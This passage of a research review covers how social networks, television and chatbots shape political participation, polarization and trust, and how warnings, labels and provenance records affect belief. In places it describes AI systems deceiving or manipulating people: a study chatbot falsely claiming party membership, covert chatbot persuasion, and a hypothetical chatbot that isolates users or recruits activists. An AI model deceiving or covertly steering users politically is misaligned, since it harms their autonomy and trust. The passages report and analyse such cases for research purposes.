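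*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) matched 6.3 million of these users to public voting records. The reminder with pictures raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points. The estimated average effect of the reminder without pictures was zero, with a margin of error of about half a point, so a small effect is possible.

Close friends of people who got the message also became more likely to vote. Bond and colleagues identified close friends by how often they interacted on Facebook, and found no such effect on other Facebook friends. They estimate that the message brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through close friends. The second figure is less certain because it comes from multiplying a very small effect per friendship by a huge number of friendships.

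*Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) found the effect again with a similar banner in the 2012 presidential election. It estimated a direct effect of 0.24 points and about 270,000 extra votes, two-thirds of them through close friends. This time the banner was tested separately from ordinary feed posts reporting that a friend had voted. Only the banner influenced people's close friends. The posts also lacked the button and the polling-place link, so their position in the feed may not explain the difference.

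Facebook's reminder without pictures did less to raise turnout than the text reminders to Resistbot's users. But those users had sought out a political service, while Facebook's reminder went to almost every adult who logged in that day. People uninvolved in politics may need to see a friend voting, whereas knowing where to go may be enough for those who already contact elected officials.

The message gave no advice on whom to vote for, and 98% of users in the experiment saw the version with pictures. A less scrupulous company could show such a banner to only one party's supporters, who would have no reason to suspect that others had not seen it.

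### VK, protest and hate crime

Protest takes more effort than voting, and in Russia it is also more dangerous. In December 2011, fraud in the parliamentary elections set off demonstrations across the country. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) asked in *Social Media and Protest Participation* whether VK, Russia's most popular social network, had contributed to the protests. Of the 625 cities they studied, 133 had a protest on the first weekend after the election.

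Young, educated cities might have both more VK users and more protesters, so simply comparing cities with many and few users would be misleading. The researchers instead relied on chance differences in where VK first spread. Pavel Durov founded the network in 2006, just after graduating from Saint Petersburg State University, and its first users were mostly students who had attended when he did. Friends and relatives in their home cities joined early, and VK stayed more popular there for years. This let the researchers compare cities that had sent many students to the university in Durov's years with cities that had sent them a little earlier or later.

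*Social Media and Protest Participation* estimates that 10% more VK users in a city raised the chance of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. These figures should be treated as approximate, because the 2023 *Online Corrigendum to "Social Media and Protest Participation"* cites methods for dealing with weak instruments. An instrument is a source of near-random variation, here the students' home cities. Estimates can be unreliable when the instrument only loosely predicts the variable whose effect is being estimated.

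Enikolopov and colleagues conclude that VK mostly made it easier for people who were already unhappy to organize. VK does not seem to have turned people against the government. Cities with more users gave the government more votes, and in a survey a few weeks before the election, people there were less likely to say they were ready to protest. There was also no sign of greater polarization.

Two other patterns support the coordination explanation. The effect on protest was larger in bigger cities, where coordination is harder. Large cities whose residents were split between VK and Facebook also had fewer protests. This split would matter if people needed to know which of their friends were going, but not if they only needed news of the fraud, which spread on both networks.

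In the survey, readiness to protest was lower in cities with more VK users, which makes it harder to argue that VK mobilized people already inclined to protest. But people answered the survey before the fraud, and a protest needs only a small minority of a city's residents. VK could have made the average resident slightly more content while helping a few thousand angry ones find each other, in which case average survey answers would have suggested that protests were unlikely.

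The same network seems to have helped people commit violence. *Social Media and Xenophobia* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2020) found that VK led to more ethnic hate crimes in Russia, but only in cities where nationalist feeling was already strong. It measured that feeling by support for Rodina, a party that ran on a xenophobic platform, in 2003, before VK existed. According to a FREE Policy Briefs summary, 10% more VK users led to 20% more hate crimes in the cities where Rodina had been strongest, but had no significant effect where it had been weakest.

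The increase was larger for crimes with several attackers, which suggests that coordination was part of the cause, since those attackers have to find each other. VK also changed attitudes. The abstract of *Social Media and Xenophobia* reports a survey experiment which found that social media had made young and less educated people more xenophobic, but no more willing to say so openly. People who became xenophobic through social media may therefore have added to the crimes, alongside people who already held such views.

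The two Russian studies are not fully independent, because they cover the same network and share two researchers. They also measure the effect of access to VK, not of how it ranked posts. Still, their findings fit those of the petition experiment, in which most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. The Internet Research Agency's rallies also drew on causes that Americans already cared about. A manipulator who wants people to act may have more success finding sympathizers and connecting them than trying to create new ones.

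### Whether polarized people are the ones who act

The mobilization claim often rests on the assumption that polarization leads to action, because people who hate the other side will do more to defeat it. Strong partisans tend to vote and campaign more than other people. But campaigning may also make people more partisan, or an interest in politics may lead to both.

When researchers changed people's access to social media, participation and polarization did not move together. Leaving Facebook lowered participation about five times as much, in standard deviations, as it lowered affective polarization, and the effect on polarization may have been zero. VK increased protest participation without polarizing people. Hostile posts on X polarized people but had no clear effect on what they did there. Lasting hatred may still make people more active, since a change of two degrees for a week is a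 weak test. But these results do mean that a rise in hostility is poor evidence of a rise in action, and vice versa.

Some political scientists, most prominently Diana Mutz, have worried that people who hear opposing views from friends may become more tolerant but also take part less in politics, because they become less sure of their own side or less willing to offend anyone by taking a stand. If that is right, anything that makes people less hostile might also make them more passive. Researchers disagree about whether hearing opposing views reduces participation.

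Another of the 2020 experiments shows how hard this is to test by changing a feed. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), researchers cut the content that 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. The users saw more from the other side and less uvcivil language, but none of eight measures of their attitudes changed detectably, including affective polarization and belief in false claims. Without a detectable change in attitudes, the experiment can't show how such a change would affect participation.

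A stronger test would be to repeat the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues through an election and then check who voted, but this would need far more people. If 60% of the comparison group votes, a study needs nearly 38,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a one-point change in turnout. A university team with a browser extension could not run an experiment that large, though a platform easily could.

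### A chatbot that made partisans less hostile

AI can also reduce hostility. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) describes a September 2025 experiment in which 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discussed a political issue of their choice with a chatbot for up to four exchanges. The researchers randomly presented the chatbot as a member of the participant's own party or the other party, and told it to agree or disagree with the participant.

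Before talking to the chatbot, participants rated their own party an average of 47.5 points warmer than the other party. Compared with people who talked to an agreeing member of their own party, those who talked to an agreeing member of the other party ended up with a gap 5.3 points smaller, mostly because they felt warmer toward the other party. Talking to a disagreeing member of their own party reduced the gap by 3.1 points, but mostly because people felt cooler toward their own party.

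People also came to see the other party as less extreme. After a chatbot opponent agreed with them on an issue, they perceived the gap between the parties on that issue as 9.6 points smaller. Whether this made their perceptions more accurate depends on the issue, since one chatbot's agreement is not evidence of what millions of voters think. Their own positions did not change.

The effect is hard to interpret because nobody in the experiment skipped the conversation or discussed something else. Part of the gap could have come from the chatbot that agreed with its own side, if it made people more partisan. A chatbot from the other party that disagreed also seemed to reduce hostility, but that effect disappeared among people who had correctly identified its position.

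Nearly all the effects were gone when the participants took another survey at least a month later. The chatbots that changed opinions about policy had similarly short-lived effects. A single conversation can shift feelings for a while, but people then go back to the news, friends and feeds that shaped those feelings.

Repeating the conversations might make the effect last, but companies would have little commercial reason to offer them. Participants found the conversations that challenged their expectations less satisfying, even though the discussion was at least as good. A system that ranks content by what users enjoy or respond to would probably show fewer of these conversations. The method also relies on a chatbot falsely claiming to belong to a party, which would be deceptive outside a study if users took the claim seriously. A company could avoid this deception by showing people real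 members of the other party who agree with them on something.

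## Television in the United States and Italy: withdrawal and mobilization together

Television has had decades to change whole populations, whereas the feed experiments lasted weeks or months and chatbots have been in wide use for only about four years. In the United States, the spread of cable and the internet seems to have made some people less involved in politics and others more involved. In Italy, children who grew up with more entertainment television were less interested in politics as adults and more likely to vote for populists. Neither change required people to believe fabricated content.

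### How cable let Americans skip the news

For decades most Americans had only a few channels, and the big networks all showed the news in the early evening. Many people who wanted entertainment watched the news anyway, because they first decided to watch television and then settled for the least objectionable program. The three network newscasts together had a market share of almost 90%.

The political scientist Markus Prior argued in *News vs. Entertainment* (2005) that cable and the internet ended this accidental education. His *Post-Broadcast Democracy* (2007) reports that by 2005 the average viewer could choose from about 100 channels. People who used to sit through the news because nothing better was on could now watch a comedy, and people who liked news could watch it all day.

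On this account, people can stop following the news without the numbness or distrust that Ovadya and Wehsener feared. They may never have been very interested in the news. A shrinking audience is therefore weak evidence that people's trust has changed.

### Who voted more and who voted less

To test the idea, Prior surveyed 2,358 randomly selected Americans in early 2002 and questioned 1,650 of them again a year later. Respondents ranked their four favorite kinds of television from a list of ten, including news, sports, soap operas and music videos. Prior turned the answers into a score for preferring entertainment, from 0 for people who ranked news first to 5 for people who said they disliked news. Half the sample scored 4, meaning they neither ranked news nor said they disliked it.

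Prior expected this preference to matter only for people who had a choice of what to watch, so he estimated an interaction, which lets the effect of one variable depend on another. After adjusting for education, age, income, earlier voting and other differences, he estimated:

log-odds of voting = 0.38C + 1.09I + 0.06E − 0.17(C × E) − 0.26(I × E) + other terms

C is 1 for people with cable or satellite television and 0 for everyone else, I is 1 for people with a home internet connection and 0 for everyone else, and E is the entertainment score. Log-odds are a way of expressing a probability, and they rise as it rises. For people with neither technology, only the 0.06 remains, which is too small to distinguish from zero, so their taste in television made no clear difference to whether they voted.

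Having both technologies changes the log-odds of voting by 1.47 − 0.43E, which is positive when the score E is below about 3.4. Having both therefore raised the predicted chance of voting among people who put news in their top four and lowered it among everyone else. The predicted chance rose from about 65% to 82% for the roughly 30% who put news in their top three, and fell from about 69% to 64% for the slightly more than half who did not rank news at all.

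These predictions, weighted by the size of each group, imply that giving everyone both technologies would have raised turnout by about three points, because the gain was larger than the loss. That figure is unreliable because Prior used people's own reports of whether they had voted, and people often say they voted when they didn't. Still, his results do not support a forecast of falling turnout overall. Prior started from the puzzle that average turnout and political knowledge had hardly changed while the amount of available news had multiplied.

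Knowledge followed the same pattern. Among people with both technologies, those who liked news most answered about two more of 15 questions correctly than those who disliked it, even after Prior adjusted for what they had known a year earlier. The gap was about three times as large as the one between the most and least educated.

People chose whether to buy cable or an internet connection, so these are not experimental results. News lovers who bought cable may have been becoming keener voters anyway. For turnout, the interaction with cable was not statistically significant once Prior adjusted for earlier voting, though the interaction with internet access was. He found similar interactions with cable in five other surveys from 1996 to 2000, but there he could only infer people's tastes from whether they watched a few shows such as *Jeopardy* and *Jerry Springer*. *Increased Media Choice and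 Political Knowledge Gaps*, a study of 18 democracies by Haugsgjerd, Hesstvedt and Karlsen, calls the claim that choice widens such gaps "often-stated, but disputed".

### More partisan elections without persuasion

Prior (2007) wrote in *So much news, so few fans* that the danger for entertainment fans was that they would "no longer vote at all", not that they would vote for more extreme candidates. If those fans are less partisan than people who follow the news, their absence makes elections more partisan.

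Suppose, using invented numbers, that 400 of 1,000 citizens are news fans and 600 are entertainment fans. Strong partisans make up 80% of the news fans and 30% of the entertainment fans.

| | News fans voting | Entertainment fans voting | Total votes | Strong partisans among voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before cable (60% and 60% vote) | 240 | 360 | 600 | 50% |
| After cable (75% and 50% vote) | 300 | 300 | 600 | 55% |

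The number of votes stays the same and nobody changes their mind, but strong partisans become a larger share of the electorate. A candidate would have more reason to please them. A researcher who saw only the election results might conclude that partisan television had radicalized the voters.

Prior's 2005 article tested whether turnout diverged between news fans and entertainment fans, but not whether entertainment fans were less partisan. His results fit both the withdrawal claim and a weak version of the mobilization claim, since some people became less active and others more so. But the news fans were not necessarily serving anyone else's ends, and it is usually considered good for a democracy when better-informed people vote more often.

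### Berlusconi's channels and the accident of hills

Italy is a closer test of whether people first become passive and then become easier to manipulate. In the early 1980s the businessman Silvio Berlusconi built a network of private channels, later called Mediaset. They showed soap operas, action series, cartoons, quiz shows and sports, but no news until 1991. The state broadcaster, RAI, concentrated on news, educational programs and political talk shows. Berlusconi entered politics only in December 1993, when he founded the party Forza Italia, and his coalition won the election three months later.

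*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2017) compares Italian towns that could receive Mediaset by 1985, when it reached about half the population, with towns that got it later. By 1990 almost everyone could watch it. Richer places tended to get it earlier, so a simple comparison would have mixed up the effects of television and wealth.

The researchers therefore made use of hills. They knew the position and power of all 1,710 Mediaset transmitters in 1985. For each town they calculated the actual strength of the signal and the strength it would have had if no hills or mountains were in the way. Two towns may be equally far from a transmitter, but a ridge may block the signal to one of them. They then estimated:

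vote share = β × actual signal + γ × unobstructed signal + controls

Because the equation holds the unobstructed signal constant, β reflects differences that come from the shape of the land. The controls included altitude, ruggedness, income and education, and the researchers compared towns only with others in the same small area. The signal in 1985 had no clear relationship with how towns had voted from 1976 to 1992, as we would expect if the hills had made reception more or less random.

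A Mediaset signal one standard deviation stronger raised Forza Italia's share of the 1994 vote by 0.85 percentage points. This is the effect of only about three extra years of Mediaset, because towns that got the channels later still had them for about four years by 1990. If each year had the same effect, the channels' whole run in the 1980s added about 1.5 points to the party's share. The researchers estimate that without those broadcasts, Berlusconi's coalition would have lost 18 of the 463 districts in which the two main coalitions competed.

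The effect lasted through five elections, until 2008. In 2013 it disappeared, but the same towns gave 0.5 points more to the Five Star Movement, a new anti-establishment party led by the comedian Beppe Grillo.

### Children and retirees

Surveys linked to the same signal data suggest who cast these votes. The table shows how a signal one standard deviation stronger affected people, grouped by their age in 1985.

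| Outcome in later life | Under 10 in 1985 | 10 to 54 | 55 or older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeracy (standard deviations) | About −0.25 | No clear change | Not tested |
| Literacy (standard deviations) | About −0.2 | No clear change | Not tested |
| Interested in politics (percentage points) | −12.8 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Member of an association (percentage points) | −10.0 | No clear change | No clear change |
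| Watches news mainly on Mediaset (percentage points) | No clear change | No clear change | +16.6 |
| Votes for Forza Italia (percentage points) | +7.8 | No clear change | +9.8 |

Children and older people had watched the most television, and they were the only groups whose votes clearly changed. But the channels seem to have influenced them differently. The children grew up with weaker skills and less interest in public life. The older viewers kept their interest in politics and their memberships, but they stayed with Mediaset when it introduced news programs, which favored Berlusconi.

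The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. The two groups made up about a fifth of voters, so effects of 8 to 10 points on them would raise Forza Italia's overall share by a little under 2 points. The average effect was 2.9 points in the survey and 0.85 in the election returns. The researchers had to match people to the signal in the town where they lived when surveyed, though some had grown up elsewhere. The abstract of the version Durante and colleagues published in 2019 reports the same main findings.

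### Whether passivity made people easier to win over

The same children became less engaged and later voted for populists, but this does not show that one led to the other. The shows might have caused both separately.

Durante and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence for a link. The parties that gained most from Mediaset were those that did worst in towns with more education and more associations. In an analysis of 38 television appearances by 15 politicians, Berlusconi also used simpler words than his rivals. In 2013, Grillo used simpler words than every mainstream politician except Berlusconi. In an interview for the AEA's *Entertainment and the rise of populism* (2019), Durante argued that television had popularized a kind of language that made people more receptive to politicians who used it.

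Loyalty to Berlusconi is a less convincing explanation. People with early access to Mediaset were no more likely to know who he was in 1994. They were more likely to call him trustworthy, but they did not clearly rate him higher on five other qualities or overall. Loyalty also wouldn't explain their support for the Five Star Movement, which had long criticized him.

The results fit only part of the theory that withdrawal prepares people for mobilization. Early access to Mediaset did not lower turnout in any of the six elections from 1994 to 2013, and in 2013 turnout was half a point higher. The children withdrew from associations and from following politics, but apparently not from voting. The researchers also did not find that these people later marched, campaigned or gave money. They voted for a different party, but they would probably have voted anyway. The results therefore support the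 claim that disengaged people are easier to persuade more strongly than the claim that they are easier to mobilize.

It is also unclear whether anyone manipulated them. A politician who uses plain words may be giving voters reasons they can understand. The slanted news that older viewers watched looks more like manipulation. Nobody seems to have planned the first stage, since Berlusconi had no known political ambitions when those children were watching cartoons.

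The Italian turnout figures may be compatible with Prior's finding that entertainment fans vote less when they have more choice. The figures are averages for whole towns, so a small rise in voting among news lovers could have canceled out a small drop among entertainment fans. Italian turnout was also above 80% until 2008, so strong habits may have kept even bored people voting.

### Does news itself make people passive?

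In 1948 the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton proposed an early version of the withdrawal claim. They thought that people who spend their evenings reading and listening to the news may come to mistake knowing about a problem for doing something about it, and so be well informed and concerned but inactive. They called this the "narcotizing dysfunction" of the mass media.

Prior's results point the other way, at least for voting, since news lovers voted more when they got access to more news. In Italy, entertainment made children less engaged. This fits political scientist Robert Putnam's argument that light entertainment takes time away from collective activities, while news tends to support them.

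Lazarsfeld and Merton could still be right about more demanding kinds of action. Voting takes little time, so someone might follow every debate and vote faithfully but never attend a meeting. Prior did not measure attendance at meetings. To test the theory, researchers would need to give some people more news and record whether they spent less time organizing. Neither television study did this.

### The lonely recruit

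The idea that passive people are ready to be mobilized is older than commercial television in Italy. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), the philosopher Hannah Arendt argued that totalitarian movements drew on isolated people who had lost their place in society. In *The Politics of Mass Society* (1959), the sociologist William Kornhauser similarly argued that clubs, unions and other groups between the family and the state protect people from extremist movements, and that without these groups people are available to anyone who tries to mobilize them. But the best statistical evidence on the Nazi party, one of Arendt's main cases, contradicts this view.

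Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017), in *Bowling for Fascism*, collected directories from 229 German towns and cities in the 1920s and counted 22,127 associations, including choirs, gymnastics clubs and animal breeders' societies. In places with more associations per person than the median, about 35 in every 1,000 people joined the Nazi party between 1925 and January 1933, compared with about 28 in the other places. The relationship held after they adjusted for population and for the shares of Catholics and blue-collar workers. It also held when they counted only civic clubs, such as those for chess or hiking, and left out veterans' and other military groups.

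Historical cases suggest how this worked. Emil Wissner, a salesman in Marburg, belonged to two gymnastics clubs and a white-collar association. He joined the party in 1929 and used his position in the clubs to recruit many new members for it. The clubs gave people like him an audience that already trusted them.

Towns with many clubs might have had more Nazi sympathizers from the start. Satyanath and colleagues address this with evidence from the 19th century. Towns whose associations had sent delegates to the left-wing Democratic Congresses of 1848 still had more clubs in the 1920s, and their residents are unlikely to have inherited sympathy for Nazi ideas. Places that had more clubs in the 1860s also had faster Nazi recruitment.

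Clubs helped the party mainly where state governments were less stable. In the less stable half of the German states outside Prussia, one standard deviation more clubs was associated with 0.44 standard deviations more people joining the party. In the more stable half there was no relationship, and in Prussia, which also had a fairly stable government, it was weak and not statistically significant. Social ties seem to have spread whatever message was gaining ground locally, and the party's message had less chance to gain ground under stable governments.

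The study compares towns, so it can't prove that the people who joined the party were well connected. A lonely person who joined in a town full of clubs would count toward the result. But Satyanath and colleagues cite earlier research in Marburg, which found that new party members belonged to more clubs, on average, than people who did not join. This makes it hard to argue that the party attracted mainly isolated people.

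Mass-society theory may explain the party's votes better than its membership. In 1928, when the party won about 3% of the vote in these towns, those with one standard deviation more clubs gave it 0.9 percentage points more. In 1933 it won 40%, but the difference was only 1.4 points. Dense local clubs therefore do not account for most of its later votes, though the study does not show that those voters were isolated.

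The German and Italian results are compatible if recruiting activists differs from winning votes. A movement needs people with friends and standing to canvass for it, and can then win votes from people who take little interest in politics. This is an inference from two very different countries, but it agrees with the VK studies, in which a network helped people act by connecting them. A chatbot that isolated its users might therefore help a manipulator win votes but leave the movement short of organizers. To replace them, the chatbot would have to recruit activists itself, as Wissner did in his gymnastics clubs.

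### What carries over to AI

Prior's argument about choice applies well to AI. A chatbot usually waits for its user to raise a subject, so someone who never asks about politics may never hear about it. Anthropic counted conversations and found that users rarely bring up elections. If AI also supplies endless entertainment made to each person's taste, the news will face even stronger competition than it did from 100 channels.

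Unlike a television channel, an assistant can also answer a person's particular question. That makes political information easier to get, as it did for the Californians who used BallotBot. But Prior concluded that the main obstacle to an informed public was motivation, not ability. If so, assistants will mostly help people who already want to be informed, and the gap between them and everyone else will grow.

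AI can also restore some of the accidental exposure that cable removed. Prior suggested that political ads might be the best way to reach entertainment fans, because the ads interrupted their shows. AI-written search summaries may now play a similar role, since they reach many people who never asked for an AI answer. But they could narrow the gap only if people see summaries about the election while searching for something else, because people who search for the election are already interested in it.

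The Italian findings on skills are harder to apply to chatbots. Children watching soap operas practiced few skills, while a child with a chatbot might be copying answers or getting patient lessons. Durante and colleagues cite research suggesting that educational television improved children's skills even though entertainment harmed them. Chatbots may likewise help or harm skills, depending on whether they give children answers or lessons. Mediaset could also spread a common way of speaking because it broadcast the same programs to everyone. Assistants adapt to each user, which could weaken that effect.

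The older Italians are the closest parallel to the covert persuasion experiment on universal basic income. They enjoyed Mediaset for years before its owner had a political use for it, and they kept watching when it began to take sides. The American researchers gave people four weeks to get used to their assistant, while Mediaset's viewers had up to a decade to get used to its channels. The experiment's weak result therefore can't rule out a larger effect on people who have relied on one assistant since childhood or throughout retirement.

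Such long-term effects will be harder to measure for AI, because hills don't block chatbots, which became available almost everywhere at once. If school systems introduced assistants in randomly chosen schools a few years before the rest, researchers could later compare the pupils' skills, memberships and turnout as adults. Three extra years of exposure had a measurable effect in Italy, but the first of those children did not vote until the 1990s.

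## Warnings, labels and literacy lessons: what each does to belief and to trust

Most defenses against AI deception try to make people harder to fool. That should weaken the manipulators whom the mobilization claim describes. But if people also start doubting true reports, the defense may push them toward the withdrawal that Ovadya and Wehsener feared. So we also need to know how each measure affects belief in true reports, trust, and behavior.

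### When a little more doubt causes more mistakes

Suppose a reader sees 100 news items, 95 true and 5 false, and a campaign against fake news makes her 10 percentage points less likely to believe either kind.

| | True items she rejects | False items she believes | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before (believes 70% of true items, 30% of false) | 28.5 | 1.5 | 30 |
| After (believes 60% of true items, 20% of false) | 38 | 1 | 39 |

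Her discernment is 40 points both times, but she makes nine more mistakes because she sees 19 true items for every false one. If half the items had been false, her errors would have stayed at 30. Researchers often show people about as many false items as true ones, which hides this increase in mistakes.

If 5 of every 100 items are false, a 10-point fall in belief in false items prevents only half an error per 100 items. A fall of more than about half a point in belief in true items would cause more errors than that. The campaign in the table would do more good than harm only if believing a falsehood were more than 19 times as harmful as rejecting a truth. Believing a fake notice that the election has moved to Thursday may be that harmful, but believing a misquote of a senator is very unlikely to be.

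The numbers are invented, but the imbalance is realistic. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the vast majority of information in the average news diet is accurate. It adds that the share probably varies by platform and topic, so the same warning could help someone who gets news from anonymous accounts and harm someone who reads a good newspaper.

### Fact-checks, tips and lessons about AI

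In autumn 2022, researchers tested three common ways of countering misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two mock Facebook posts containing a fact-check, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, while a comparison group saw none of these. Each measure had a usual version and a version meant to cause less distrust. For example, the usual fact-check emphasized who had made the false claim, while the alternative focused on the claim itself.

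Everyone then rated three true statements and two invented ones on a four-point scale. In the United States, five of the six versions lowered belief in the false statements, by 0.14 to 0.37 points. Four of the six also lowered belief in the true ones, by 0.10 to 0.13 points. The Polish results were broadly similar, and the effects in Hong Kong were unclear. The alternative versions did no better overall than the usual ones.

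Fact-checks worked best. Both versions improved discernment in the United States, while the tips and the news coverage did not. But the usual fact-check lowered belief in false statements only about three times as much as belief in true ones. If points on the scale translated directly into items believed, the reader in the example would need a ratio of 19 to 1 to give up as many false beliefs as true ones. The fact-check that focused on the claim clearly reduced belief in true statements among Poles, but not among Americans.

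The damage was also mild. Most of the measures left trust in journalists, scientists and other institutions unchanged, and all the effects on Americans had disappeared a week later. This is somewhat reassuring about withdrawal, but it means the protection had disappeared too. People who see warnings about fake news every day might react differently.

Lessons about generative AI have a weaker record. In November 2023, Tulin and colleagues split 897 Canadian adults into three groups. One watched a two-minute video about how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce a fake story that Vladimir Putin had been convicted of war crimes, another watched a video about using the same tools to make art, and the third watched nothing. Everyone then judged whether the events in eight news items, four real and four AI-made, had happened.

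People who had watched the Putin video were more likely to call items fake (odds ratio 1.16). Someone who would otherwise call 50% of items fake would call about 54% fake after watching it. They became more suspicious of real and AI-made items alike, and got no better at telling them apart. When the researchers asked what they thought of the video, most said it had scared them and that they did not know "what to believe anymore", which is close to Ovadya's reality apathy.

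The evidence for extra suspicion is not strong. The main analysis treated each person's eight answers as independent, which tends to make results look more certain than they are. When the researchers instead measured each person's overall leaning toward "fake", the groups did not clearly differ. The video warned about fakes but gave no advice on spotting them, and participants did barely better than chance with or without it.

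Training that teaches a skill may do better. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience* reports that a course helped older people resist fake news. It also explains that such courses could backfire, because people usually assume that a message is true, and weakening that habit makes them reject more truths as well as catch more lies. The results may also depend on the subject. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* reports that short tips have helped people tell true political news from false for several weeks, but the health lesson it tested made American adults more skeptical of both accurate and inaccurate cancer news.

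The German readers visited their newspaper more after the quiz about AI pictures, so people can become more suspicious without reading less news, at least if they already trust a newspaper.

### Tips that point to reliable news

Another approach is to help people recognize what they can believe. Tulin and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that people are worse at recognizing true news than at spotting false news, so they have room to improve.

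Altay, De Angelis and Hoes (2024), in *Media literacy tips promoting reliable news improve discernment and enhance trust*, tested three sets of tips on 3,919 Americans. One set encouraged skepticism, one encouraged trust in reliable news, and one mixed the two. They also varied the share of news items that were true. Tips of a single kind worked best when half the items were true, while the mixture worked best when 75% were, the most realistic share they tested. The trust tips also raised trust in traditional media.

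Of the lessons tested so far, the mixture comes closest to addressing both harms. Its main risk is that people may trust an untrustworthy outlet, as older Italians seem to have done when Mediaset began to broadcast slanted news.

### A warning about persuasive chatbots

Warnings about chatbots have a narrower target. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants talked with GPT-4.1 about housing policy or with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions. The chatbot argued against each participant's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle.

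Some participants first read a few sentences warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. The warning reduced the change in people's opinions by 48%, with an uncertainty range of 37% to 60%.

The warning clearly helped, but that figure is only a rough estimate of how much. When the researchers pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced the change by 2.1 points out of 100, only a quarter of the average 8.4-point change without a warning. The two calculations probably weight the experiments differently, and the 8.4-point average is very uncertain. It may also include some change that the chatbot did not cause, since people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again.

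General trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale. That fall could be chance, and the margin of error excludes one of more than 2.4 points. So there is no sign that the warning made people stop trusting chatbots.

This does not yet show that the warning improved discernment, because every chatbot in the experiments was trying to change the person's mind. The warning may have made people resist sound arguments as much as misleading ones. In the housing experiment, the researchers told some chatbots to use facts and others to appeal to emotion, and found no sign that the warning's effect varied across conditions. A better test would include chatbots that correct a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory or a wrong registration deadline. If the warning halved their influence too, it would be causing the general skepticism it was supposed to avoid.

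We also don't know whether the warning would reduce signatures or votes. The housing experiment included a choice between two charities, but its main measure combined that choice with four opinion questions. A warning that protects opinions may have little effect on sympathizers, who supplied most of the extra signatures in the petition experiment.

In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this gave no clear extra protection. Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system such as a chatbot. Most people who open ChatGPT already know that, so a notice about persuasion, like the one Orchinik and Rand tested, would tell them something less obvious. The rule should matter more for bots that pose as people, although a covert operation has little reason to obey it.

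### Labels on AI-made content

The same law requires clear labels on deepfakes and on AI-generated text about matters of public interest, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The code is voluntary and describes ways to comply. The law firm Cobalt notes that a July amendment postponed some of the act's other deadlines but not the one for labelling.

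These labels describe how an image was made, but people seem to read them as a judgment on whether the story is true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge news posts with images. Some posts were true and some false, and each kind appeared with both AI-made and human-made images.

Labels helped people reject false posts with AI-made images, raising the share they correctly rejected from 82.1% to 84.9%. But people who saw labels also believed fewer true posts with AI-made images and more false posts with human-made ones. They may have taken a missing label to mean that the platform had checked the post. Overall, they were very slightly worse at telling true posts from false ones than people who saw no labels.

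These results could be a serious problem if platforms miss many fakes. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which only 33% of the deepfakes experts identified carried a platform label. If a label makes people 2.8 percentage points more likely to reject a false post, labeling 33 of every 100 deepfakes would add about one correct rejection per 100 views. The other 67 might seem more credible because they have no label.

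A label can also lower trust in a text without changing its influence. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports a mid-2024 experiment in which 3,861 British adults read an article on universal basic income that was designed to look like a BBC page. Half saw a notice at the end that ChatGPT had generated it. That half rated the article 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale than the others did and were slightly less interested in learning more about the policy. The notice did not clearly change their support for the policy or their concern about misinformation in general.

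If this holds for propaganda, a label would slightly reduce people's interest in political information without protecting their opinions. But everyone in the experiment read an article, so the experiment can't show how much the articles persuaded people, and if they persuaded no one, there was no influence for the label to reduce.

Familiarity with generative AI may also reduce the problem. Half the participants first read a short, neutral explanation of the technology. The label lowered their accuracy ratings by about 0.08 points, compared with about 0.24 for the others. The Canadian video about the same technology made people more suspicious, perhaps because it demonstrated a deception.

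Labels seem to affect behavior even less than belief. LeeYouk cites research in which labels that only identified content as AI-made lowered belief in misleading posts but hardly changed people's intentions to engage with them. Labels that warned people they might be misled were better suited to discouraging sharing.

### Proof of origin and production credits

A label's reliability depends on the system that decides where to put it. One method is to attach a record to the file when someone creates it. The C2PA standard, which several platforms and toolmakers have adopted, stores a cryptographically signed record of the tool, the author and the editing history. Another method is a watermark, an invisible pattern in the pixels that software can detect later.

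European law now requires something similar. Since December 2, 2026, companies whose generative AI was on the EU market before August have had to mark its output in a machine-readable format. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

These marks are easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't keep the C2PA record, and manipulation can weaken a watermark. In the audit that LeeYouk cites, researchers uploaded AI-made files that carried standard origin signals, and the platforms labeled only 61% of them. The platforms also commonly stripped the signals after upload, so anyone who then copied the file would get no record.

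Provenance records may be more useful for proving that a picture is real than for exposing a fake, because camera makers and news agencies have a reason to preserve them and deceivers have a reason to remove them. YouTube shows a "captured with a camera" notice on some videos when the C2PA record supports it. This could help people who doubt everything and make it harder for a politician to dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

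Viewers may start to distrust pictures that have no record. A witness who films police violence on an old phone could then find it harder to convince anyone, and the accused could more easily dismiss the footage as fake (the liar's dividend). A record also cannot establish that a caption is true, since a real photograph of one riot can illustrate a false story about another.

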